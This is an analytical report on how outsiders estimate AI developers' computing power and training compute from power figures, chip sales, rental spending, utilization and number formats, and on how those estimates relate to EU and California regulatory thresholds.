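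In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images have limited value for tracking computing power, because it is hard to determine the number, type or power consumption of chips from them. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images still support broad estimates of capacity and let outsiders check what companies claim. The cases above support the Federation's view on power, at least at large sites with visible cooling. Heim and Pilz still have a point about chip type, since analysts have become better at identifying it mainly by tracking sales and disclosures rather than by studying images.

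### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

Companies sometimes announce their power. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), put the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. An outsider can therefore start from the 1.9 gigawatts instead of estimating power from cooling fans. But Friar doesn't define the figure or name the chips.

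Epoch AI converts it into 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI runs the model many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range, and collects the results.

| Uncertain input | Middle value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding of the 1,900 MW | 0 | −34 to +34 MW |
| Whether the figure means IT power or facility power | × 0.99 | × 0.73 to 1.05 |
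| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | × 1.04 | × 0.90 to 1.20 |
| Delay between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its use | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| IT overhead | 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |

The first three inputs turn the announced 1,900 megawatts into an estimated IT power of 1,950 megawatts, with a range of 1,441 to 2,291. The low end comes mostly from the second input, which is whether OpenAI meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it meant IT power, partly because that usage is more common in the industry. If OpenAI meant facility power, the analyst has to divide the announced figure by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7. The estimated computing capacity would then be just over a million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low.

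The delay matters because Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, around the end of 2024. The longer chips took to go into service, the more of OpenAI's new capacity in 2025 was older H100s and H200s.

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. Epoch AI's model implies that OpenAI had about 1.48 H100s or H200s for every Blackwell chip at the end of 2025. A fleet with that mix provides about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or about 1.8 million for 1,900 megawatts. The full model's estimate is slightly lower, partly because it includes some A100s, which are older and less efficient.

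The mix of chips is the weakest part of the estimate. 1,900 megawatts would equal 1.3 million H100-equivalents if OpenAI had used only H100s, and 2.3 million if it had used only GB200s. That range is slightly wider than Epoch AI's 90% interval. Neither extreme is realistic. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the actual mix, so Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales to all its customers, after the delay. The model varies the delay but not this assumption. If OpenAI got newer chips than Nvidia's average customer, the estimate is too low.

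Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts probably excludes the capacity that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products, which could add as much as 25%. Still, the estimate looks fairly solid, and a separate one based on OpenAI's cloud spending gives almost the same total.

The starting figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it comes from a leaked memo to investors from OpenAI, a competitor. According to the memo, Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia in unknown proportions, but raising the share of Amazon's Trainium2 from 20% to 80% of the power lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 to 1.11 million H100-equivalents.

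### What the estimates leave out

All of these figures describe capacity, the most that a site can draw. According to Epoch AI, average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The 96 data centers in its database have a combined facility power of 19.6 gigawatts, including 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, so they probably consume between 12 and 16 gigawatts on average. Treating the average consumption from a site's electricity bill as its capacity would underestimate the number of chips by 20 to 40%.

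The opposite mistake is to assume that the chips work at full power all the time. A photograph can't correct this mistake because it doesn't show how fast the fans are turning. The Federation of American Scientists suggests thermal images as a next step. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can photograph heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters, which may be enough to pick out warm roofs and chillers. A single thermal image still couldn't distinguish training from serving users. That would require at least a detailed record of power use over time.

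Some of the computers at a site may not be used for AI. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that Google's data centers around Columbus, Ohio, have more than a gigawatt of computing capacity but use only about half of it for AI, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. An industry expert told Epoch AI that one building it had counted at Meta's nearby Prometheus site was not for AI, and that several others didn't hold the 129,000 H100s it had assumed were there. Epoch AI then cut its projected total from 1.2 to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

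At other sites, the cooling equipment is hard to see in satellite images. Amazon's standard data center can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover it. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space. Water-cooled chillers are also hard to spot because operators usually keep them indoors.

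It is often unclear who uses a data center. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind as the "speculative" user of the Omaha site and names no user for Horinger. A wrong guess about the owner can make the capacity estimate wrong, because analysts infer the chips from what the owner buys. In October 2026, Epoch AI named Meta as the probable owner of the chips planned for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. In the same revision, it assumed an older model for some of those chips, and the site's projected capacity fell from 3.7 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

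The largest gap in the database is the data centers it doesn't include. When it opened in November 2025, it covered 13 sites in the United States with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated the database's coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Much of the remaining capacity may be in sites below 100 megawatts, which are numerous and attract less attention.

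Researchers disagree on how small a data center satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten consider detection reliable above about 10 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists focuses its study on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and doubts that analysts could always identify even those without knowing where to look. Regulators could also search by other means, such as electricity grid data. Epoch AI finds most of its sites through announcements, news and earlier databases, so the data centers it has missed probably include any whose owners wanted to keep them secret.

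## From chip counts and dollars to chip-hours

An outsider who knows how many chips a company has, and which model, can skip the power calculation and doesn't have to interpret cooling equipment or guess what a building contains. Epoch AI trusts a chip count more than cooling evidence and uses it to check the cooling estimate when it has both. But companies seldom publish chip counts, so analysts calculate most of them from sales figures. If a company rents its computers, analysts can also calculate chip-hours directly from its spending, without a chip count.

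### Counting chips from sales

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter but not the number of chips it sold. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price:

*chips sold = revenue from that model ÷ average price per chip*

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it was 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. Price probably explains some of the error. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip, while Epoch AI's split of the revenue gives Hopper about $126 billion. That would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each, and the average price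 would have to be near $30,000 to bring the count down to about 4.2 million.

When Huang spoke of 6 million Blackwells, he was counting dies, the separate pieces of silicon. Each Blackwell chip contains two dies and each GB200 unit contains two chips, so 6 million dies make 3 million chips, or 1.5 million GB200 units. An analyst who mistook dies for chips and also used the peak speed "with sparsity" from Nvidia's data sheet would overestimate the computing capacity by a factor of four.

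Counts are less certain for companies that design chips for their own use. Google buys its TPUs from the chip company Broadcom at a price neither discloses. Epoch AI estimates what a TPU costs to manufacture and then adds Broadcom's profit:

*price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)*

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible, so the price could be between $2,000 and $2,860, and the number of chips a given sum buys could vary by a factor of 1.4. Price estimates from different sources differ about as much. Epoch AI's median price for the TPU v7 is $12,000, but one research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same spending.

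The error was larger for Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of them. It attributed roughly one million chips to two data centers built for Anthropic, then guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held. The next month Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", so the estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8. No such disclosure exists for Huawei's Ascend chips, and estimates of 2025 production range from 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). The Commerce Department may have counted only chips that China made without foreign parts.

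Chips also take time to enter service after they are sold. Nvidia records a sale on delivery, often to a company that still has to build the chips into servers. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, used to take about three months to put delivered hardware into service, but had cut that to weeks by late 2025. Early in 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200s for months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of those were running if the usual delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

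A delay also reduces the chip-hours a purchase supplies in its first year. A purchase of 100,000 chips on January 1 supplies 876 million chip-hours by the end of December if the chips start running at once, 657 million if they start a quarter later, and 438 million if two quarters later.

A chip count is the best starting point when the owner states it and names the chip. Counts that analysts derive from sales are accurate to within about 15% for Nvidia as a whole, but have been much less accurate elsewhere. They also don't show who used the chips.

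### Rental spending and the price of a chip-hour

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers, and a rental bill converts to chip-hours in one step:

*chip-hours = rental spending ÷ price per chip-hour*

The result depends entirely on the price. For $1 billion of spending on H100s:

| Price per H100-hour | Chip-hours | H100s running all year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 667 million | 76,000 |
| $2.00 | 500 million | 57,000 |
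| $3.00 | 333 million | 38,000 |

All three prices are realistic. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks the price of one-year H100 contracts through a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The price rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as demand for AI services exceeded the supply of chips. A billion dollars bought 588 million chip-hours at the October price and 426 million at the March price.

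Prices on cloud companies' websites vary far more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in an October 2026 update, lists H100s at $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. These prices are a poor guide to what an AI company pays. SemiAnalysis explains that providers tend to leave their posted prices unchanged for long periods and then change them abruptly, while most rentals happen under private contracts of six months or more. AI developers dominate the market for contracts of four or five years, which can each cover 50 or 100 megawatts. The rate in such a contract may be years old and could be well above or below today's market price, so an analyst has to know when the developer signed it.

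The price must also match the chip. In August 2025, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI cites, an H100 cost $1.30 an hour on a three-year contract and a GB200 cost $3.30. At those prices, a billion dollars would buy 769 million H100-hours but only 303 million GB200-hours. Since a GB200 is 2.53 times as fast, the two purchases supply almost the same computing capacity. An analyst who doesn't know the chip can therefore use a price per H100-equivalent-hour, as Epoch AI does.

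That shortcut may now be less reliable. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median posted price for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. The providers and chips in the index change from month to month, so these figures show little more than the direction of prices.

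A recent contract shows how large the error can get. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, from October 2026, for 110,000 chips. Epoch AI presumes that they are Blackwells, with the capacity of about 280,000 H100s. On that assumption, Google pays $11.46 per chip-hour, or $4.50 per H100-equivalent-hour. Someone who knew only the monthly payment and assumed a price of $2 per H100-equivalent-hour would estimate 630,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI also thinks Google's own AI lab may get its computing for less than $1 per H100-equivalent-hour, because it mostly uses TPUs and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit.

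### Purchases and construction budgets

A company that buys its chips pays at the start and uses them for years, so dividing the purchase cost by a rental price would give a meaningless number of chip-hours. An analyst can instead use the cost to estimate the number of chips, after allowing for everything else in the order. To estimate a cluster's hardware cost, Epoch AI multiplies the public price of its chips by 1.64 for the rest of the servers, by 1.23 for the network that connects them, and by 0.85 for the discount that large buyers usually get. The combined factor is 1.71, so an analyst who divided the total hardware cost by the chip price alone would overestimate the number of chips by 71%.

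Getting from a purchase to the cost of one training run means spreading the purchase over the hardware's life. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, assume that hardware loses value as better chips appear, so that after a year it is worth about 72% of its original price. They charge a training run for the value lost while it lasts:

*hardware cost of a run ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32*

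There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss (0.14 × ln 10). Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $800 million to buy, but that the final training run used up only $40 million of hardware value and electricity. Treating the $800 million as the cost of the run would overestimate its compute by a factor of 20.

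They also priced the same kinds of runs at cloud rental rates, which gave costs about twice as high on average. A developer's statement that a model cost $50 million is therefore ambiguous by about a factor of two. If the developer calculated the cost of using its own chips, the $50 million covered roughly twice as many chip-hours as it would at rental rates.

The assumed life of the hardware matters nearly as much. Epoch AI estimates that a data center with one gigawatt of IT power, filled with GB200s, costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. That rises to about $13 billion if the computers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. At 2,090 watts per chip, the site holds about 478,000 GB200s, which supply 4.2 billion chip-hours a year. The owner's cost is therefore about $2.00 per chip-hour, and changing only the life of the computers moves it between $1.70 and $3.10.

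Company accounts can combine the costs of rented and owned computing in one line. SpaceX reported that its AI business spent about $1.8 billion more on "infrastructure" and "cloud computing" in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI thinks much of the increase was depreciation of equipment the company owns, such as networks and buildings. Dividing the whole increase by a rental price would count that equipment as rented chips.

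A construction budget can be used to estimate a site's capacity, but not its chip-hours until the site opens. Epoch AI uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utility connections. The cost is typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. In November 2025, Epoch AI published a figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which leaves out part of the computing equipment. Dividing that figure by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the estimate has hardly changed.

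At $38 billion per gigawatt, a $10 billion data center has about 263 megawatts of IT power. Mistakenly applying the $26 billion figure to the whole budget would give 385 megawatts. Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every type of chip, because that cost has stayed nearly flat from one generation to the next. An analyst therefore can't tell from the budget which chips the site will hold. Estimating compute from construction spending means converting the budget to power first, so the estimate has the same uncertainty about chip type as one based on power and also depends on an assumed cost per watt.

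### OpenAI's spending compared with its power

OpenAI is the best test of estimates based on rental spending, because it also disclosed its power. It owned little computing hardware in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so its cloud bills cover nearly everything it used. The bills were reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to estimate the annual rate of spending at the end of each year, then divides that rate by rental prices at the time. Epoch AI's other model starts from OpenAI's power in gigawatts and an assumed mix of chips.

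| H100-equivalents (90% interval) | From spending | From power |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) |

The two estimates for the end of 2025 differ by 6%. One depends on prices and the other on power, so they share few assumptions, which makes their agreement more persuasive. Some of the agreement must still be luck, because the spending estimate's interval is wide enough to allow a much larger difference.

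The awkward step is getting from a yearly total to a year-end rate. OpenAI's bill was much higher in December 2025 than in January, and the total shows only the average. If spending grew at a steady exponential rate, by a factor of G each year, the rate at the start of the year is

*starting rate = yearly total × ln G ÷ (G − 1)*

OpenAI's spending grew by a factor of 2.4, so its $16.3 billion for 2025 implies that its annual rate rose from $10.2 billion at the start of the year to $24.4 billion at the end. At $1.70 an hour, the price of one-year contracts that October, $24.4 billion a year pays for 1.64 million H100s, which happens to match Epoch AI's median. The 2025 total of $16.3 billion would pay for 1.09 million, a third fewer.

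Real spending doesn't grow so smoothly. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. With steady growth, it would have been spending at a rate of $4 billion a year at the end of 2024, but Epoch AI finds that other growth patterns would give $2.5 billion to $5 billion. It estimates a rate of about $3.6 billion and a price of $1.95 per chip-hour, which implies 209,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

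Quarterly accounts reduce the problem. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), a rate of $17.9 billion a year. But FutureSearch puts the second quarter alone at $5.6 billion, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the third at nearly $10 billion, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. Parekh's *AI* (2026) charts Anthropic's quarterly compute costs from the start of 2025, using the same filing as EconoTimes. Even quarterly figures will miss a sudden jump. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic's chips from SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of them in December, so the 2026 accounts will include at most one month at that rate.

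OpenAI's larger gap, 32% at the end of 2024, may come from the assumed rental price. On the steady growth curve, OpenAI was then spending $10.2 billion a year, which would pay for 506,000 H100-equivalents at $2.30 an hour or 384,000 at $3.03. H100s rented for about $3 in 2023. If OpenAI was still paying 2023 prices for much of its fleet, the spending and power estimates would agree. Epoch AI relies on the power model for both years because OpenAI disclosed its gigawatts for a specific date, so the calculation doesn't require a guess about how spending grew.

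### Anthropic's smaller bill

The same comparison works badly for Anthropic. Its $6.8 billion was about 42% of OpenAI's cloud spending in 2025, but its power at the end of the year was about 75% of OpenAI's, based on the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI's memo to investors gave for Anthropic. The memo stressed OpenAI's lead, as taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. If OpenAI understated Anthropic's power, the gap between the two ratios is even wider.

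Epoch AI offers four possible explanations:

- Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in 2025, so that the year's bill includes little of it.
- It may pay less for computing, because many of its chips are Amazon Trainiums and Google TPUs.
- Its chips may do less work per watt, so that it needs more power for the same computing capacity.
- The spending and power figures may rest on different accounting.

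Lower efficiency can't explain much, because Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity already allow for it and still put Anthropic at 68% of OpenAI's total (1.19 million H100-equivalents compared with 1.74 million).

Price could explain most of the rest. If spending grew steadily at both companies, Anthropic was spending $10.8 billion a year by the end of 2025 and OpenAI $24.4 billion. Dividing by Epoch AI's capacity estimates gives $1.03 per H100-equivalent-hour for Anthropic and $1.60 for OpenAI. A difference of that size is believable, since Epoch AI cites an estimate that a Trainium2, with about two-thirds of an H100's speed, costs Amazon only $4,000, while an H100 sells for more than $20,000.

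Late growth probably contributed too. Subtracting the second quarter of 2026 from the half-year total leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter, or $13.4 billion a year. If Anthropic's bill was already that high in December 2025, it was paying $1.28, still well below OpenAI's price. This comparison is rough because the newer accounts may include infrastructure that the $6.8 billion excludes.

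Someone who knew only how much each company spent, and assumed both paid the same price for compute, would have estimated Anthropic's capacity at 42 to 44% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's power-based figure is one and a half times as high. Spending is therefore more useful for checking one company over time than for comparing companies that use different chips.

### A few tens of millions of dollars

All of these estimates are for whole companies, whose spending also covers experiments and serving users. Sometimes a developer gives the cost of a single model. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI used that figure to estimate the model's training compute at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26.

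A simple calculation shows why the range is so wide. At $2 an hour, $1 million buys 500,000 H100-hours, which yield 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilization in 16-bit format. At that rate, the bottom of the range would cost $15 million, the central estimate $48 million and the top $140 million. Since $140 million is well above a few tens of millions, the top of the range makes sense only if Anthropic paid less per chip-hour or got more operations out of each one. For example, training in 8-bit format at the same utilization would cut the cost to $70 million.

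The range covers a factor of nine, or about a factor of three on either side of the central estimate, and Epoch AI doesn't attach a probability to it. It runs from just above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to California's threshold. The remark therefore suggests that the model exceeded the EU threshold, though at the low end the margin is small.

The margin is thin for Mistral Large, a French model from 2024. Epoch AI combined the model's known training cost with prices from Scaleway, a French cloud company, and estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the threshold of 10^25. If Mistral paid 11% more per chip-hour than Epoch AI assumed, the model would fall below the threshold.

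## How many operations a chip-hour yields: utilization and number format

An H100 running at its 16-bit peak would perform 3.56 × 10^18 operations in an hour. Developers usually get between 1 and 2 × 10^18 useful operations per hour from it in pre-training, and may get less than a tenth of the peak in reinforcement learning. An estimate of training compute can therefore be far off even when the chip-hours are exactly right. The analyst also needs the utilization and the number format, and a common mistake is to combine a utilization measured for one format with the peak speed of another.

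### Why chips fall short of their peak

A chip reaches its peak speed only while multiplying large blocks of numbers that are already loaded. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that these multiplications took about 70% of the running time for Llama 3.1 405B, but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. Most of the remaining time went to steps such as sorting and moving data, which add almost nothing to the operation count.

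Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently because their parts, the experts, are spread across many chips, which have to send each token to the right experts and collect the results. Without optimization, this traffic can take up to 60% of training time in a model like DeepSeek-V3. The experts are also small, so each multiplication is small. Some experts receive more tokens than others, which leaves the chips holding those that receive fewer idle.

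Developers also split large models by layer, so that chips pass work along in sequence and the later ones sit idle until the first results arrive. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that each training step took 19.9 seconds, including about 2.1 seconds of such waiting. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips to comply with export rules. Up to 20 of each chip's processing units handled communication instead of calculation.

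Hardware also fails, about once every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips according to Erben and colleagues. A developer who measures utilization while training is running leaves out the time lost to these failures, but a rental bill includes it. Multiplying billed hours by measured utilization therefore overestimates the total compute, by somewhat less than 10% at the rate of lost time Meta reported for Llama 3.1.

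### The ranges that analysts use

Epoch AI takes 30 to 50% utilization as typical for large pre-training runs. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60%, taken from a 2022 paper. The choice matters because the top of the range is 1.7 times the bottom for Epoch AI and three times the bottom for Erben and colleagues.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI article on two Chinese developers, assumes 15 to 35% utilization for pre-training. Denain and Wu chose a lower range because those developers use H800s, which have the H100's peak speed but move data more slowly.

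All these ranges are based on few measurements. When Epoch AI studied why training compute had grown, it had utilization estimates for only 22 models. Among those, utilization rose by a factor of 1.1 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2, so it may not have risen.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers to problems, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers takes most of the time.

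A model writes slowly because it has to finish each token before starting the next, and the chip must fetch the parameters from memory again for each one. In pre-training the whole text already exists, so the chip can fetch a parameter once and use it on thousands of tokens. During writing, the chip can use each fetched parameter on many answers at once, but only until the shorter answers are finished.

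*RollPacker* (2025) reports that writing answers took about 70% of each training step for a model with 14 billion parameters. Three-quarters of the answers ended within roughly 1,100 tokens, but the longest ran to 16,000. Chips that had finished their short answers sat idle until the whole batch was complete. In *BatchGen*'s (2026) tests, the last eight or fewer answers accounted for 30 to 80% of the writing time. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) describes a run where chips spent half their time waiting for the slowest one. These papers all propose remedies for the waste, so they may have picked workloads where it is severe. But *TAILROLL*, from November 2026, still puts writing at 50 to 76% of step time.

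None of these figures is a utilization in the sense used here. *RollPacker* reports "utilization" of nearly 80% at the start of a batch, but that is the share of the chip's processing units that were busy, and a unit counts as busy even when it is mostly waiting for memory. Anyone who multiplied such a figure from a monitoring tool by the chip's peak speed would greatly overestimate the number of operations.

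Denain and Wu give two ranges for utilization in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% in the main text of their article and 1 to 10% in the appendix, and don't explain the difference. The timing measurements fit the first range better. If generating text takes 50 to 80% of the time and the chips run at 40% utilization during the rest, average utilization is 8 to 20% even if generation contributes no operations. The lower range would require the parameter updates to be inefficient too, which is possible, especially for small or experimental runs.

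The uncertainty is large enough to change which legal thresholds a run is estimated to cross. In 16-bit format, 100 million H100-hours of pre-training at 40% utilization yield 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The same hours of reinforcement learning yield between 1.8 × 10^25 and 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP using the main text's utilization range, and between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3.6 × 10^25 using the appendix's. The lowest estimate is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. An outsider who knows only the total chip-hours can't tell how a developer divided them between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

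An estimate based on parameters and tokens can be too low when a model trains on answers it generated. Six operations per parameter per token cover training on an answer but omit the two per parameter per token needed to generate it. Erben and colleagues would count both, for the same reason they count AlphaGo Zero's self-play.

### Useful operations and repeated ones

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but a chip often has too little memory to keep them all, so developers discard some and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6, so the chips perform 1.33 × 10^25 operations in a run with 10^25 useful ones.

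*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, separates two measures for this reason. Model FLOP utilization, the ordinary measure, counts only useful operations, while hardware FLOP utilization also counts repeated ones. A run with a model FLOP utilization of 40% that repeats every forward pass has a hardware FLOP utilization of 53%.

No standard correction converts one into the other, because the amount of recalculation depends on the chip and the software. In Nvidia's tests with DeepSeek-V3, the H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, had to recalculate four kinds of intermediate results, while the GB200, which has 192 gigabytes, had to recalculate only one.

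The AI Act sets its threshold on the "cumulative amount of computation used for training", which could mean all the operations the chips perform or only the useful ones. In practice it seems to mean useful operations. Developers may count from either the hardware or the model's design, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, and the simple count from the design leaves out repeated operations. Erben and colleagues' hardware formula uses model FLOP utilization, which also leaves them out. On this reading, a developer whose chips perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations, repeating every forward pass, can declare 9 × 10^24 and stay below the threshold. An inspector who counted every operation on the chips would get a figure a third higher than the developer's, slightly more than the 30% error the Commission allows.

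### Number formats

Halving the number of bits used for each number typically doubles a chip's peak speed. The newest chips are faster still in 4-bit format, which Nvidia's training software also supports. Actual training speeds up much less, because much of the work besides multiplication doesn't get faster.

Nvidia's tests show this on Blackwell chips. The table uses an 8-bit peak of 5,007 trillion operations per second for the GB200, which is 2.53 times the H100's, and a 16-bit peak of half that.

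| Model and chip | Format | Useful operations per second (trillions) | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, H100 | 8-bit | 368 | 37% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | 16-bit | 857 | 34% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | 8-bit | 1,048 | 42% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B, H100 | 16-bit | 320 | 32% | – |
| Qwen3-235B, GB200 | 16-bit | 750 | 30% | – |
| Qwen3-235B, GB200 | 8-bit | 919 | 37% | 18% |

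Switching the GB200 from 16-bit to 8-bit doubled its peak speed but raised its actual speed by only 22 or 23%. Utilization was between 30 and 42% of the 16-bit peak in every result, in line with Epoch AI's usual range of 30 to 50%, but the 8-bit results were only around 20% of the 8-bit peak. The usual range therefore works reasonably well with the 16-bit peak, even for 8-bit training, but badly with the 8-bit peak.

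Most developers probably do somewhat worse than this. Nvidia ran its tests on 256 to 1,024 chips with the best settings it could find, and forced the tokens to spread evenly among the experts. PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training* describes a test of DeepSeek-V3 on 256 B200s that processed 859 tokens per second in 16-bit format. Nvidia's test on GB200s processed 3,298 per chip. If PyTorch's figure is also per chip, as its size suggests, utilization was only about 8%. The PyTorch test used longer texts and repeated every forward pass, but differences in software must explain much of the gap. Using 8-bit numbers for part of the model made the PyTorch test 7% faster.

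H100-equivalents are a unit of 8-bit speed, so an analyst can mistakenly combine the 8-bit peak with a utilization rate measured against the 16-bit peak. Suppose a developer is estimated to have used 30,000 H100-equivalents for 60 days, at 40% of the 16-bit peak. That peak is 989 trillion operations per second, so the total is 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Using the 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion instead gives 1.2 × 10^26, which would wrongly put the total above California's threshold. The mistake is easy to miss because the 8-bit peak and the 40% rate are both standard figures and the units agree.

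### Should every operation count the same?

Thresholds don't distinguish between number formats. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an industry group of leading AI developers, recommends this approach, and so do Erben and colleagues. They argue that models trained with the same number of operations turn out nearly as capable in either format. There is good evidence for this with 8-bit training. DeepSeek's engineers compared the formats on models with 16 and 230 billion parameters and found a relative loss of accuracy below 0.25%. A PyTorch test on a 16-billion-parameter model showed no difference over 1,500 training steps.

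*The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a FLOP is becoming an inconsistent unit as chips diverge in their number formats, memory and basic design. The objection is stronger for more extreme formats, such as that of BitNet, an experimental design that stores each parameter in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the usual formula could drop to as little as 0.16 for such a model. Training that counts as 10^26 FLOP under the usual formula would then count as 2.7 × 10^24, well under the EU threshold.

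The study got 0.16 by dividing 6 by about 38, the factor by which energy use per operation falls. But using less energy for an operation doesn't reduce the number of operations, and elsewhere the same study would count all formats equally. A regulator who adopted the lower figure would let developers reduce their counted compute about 38-fold by changing format.

Sparsity creates a similar problem on a smaller scale. Some Nvidia chips can skip half of a model's parameters if the developer has set them to zero in a fixed pattern. The advertised speeds "with sparsity" are doubled because they count the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them. Erben and colleagues would count only operations on nonzero parameters when working from the model, but use the doubled peak when working from the hardware. The two counts agree only if the utilization also leaves out the skipped operations.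 Otherwise the hardware count is twice the model count.

A single run can also mix formats. The correct peak then depends on the share *s* of operations that use 8-bit numbers:

*effective peak = 16-bit peak ÷ (1 − s/2)*

On an H100, the effective peak is 1,648 trillion operations per second if 80% of the operations are 8-bit, and 1,041 trillion if 10% are. An outsider rarely knows *s*. Even the developer may not know it when two programs share a chip, such as one training in 16-bit and another answering users in 8-bit, because the chip's monitoring doesn't separate them. In that case, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak of the smallest format. They accept that this may overestimate the compute, but think such sharing is rare in the largest training runs. With 10% of operations in 8-bit, the rule would overstate the peak by 90%. A run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would be estimated at 1.1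 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the EU threshold.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek (2024) published the chip-hours and design of DeepSeek-V3, so outsiders can check all this against a real run. The company trained the model mostly with 8-bit multiplications on a cluster of 2,048 H800s.

The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well below the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is far above it.

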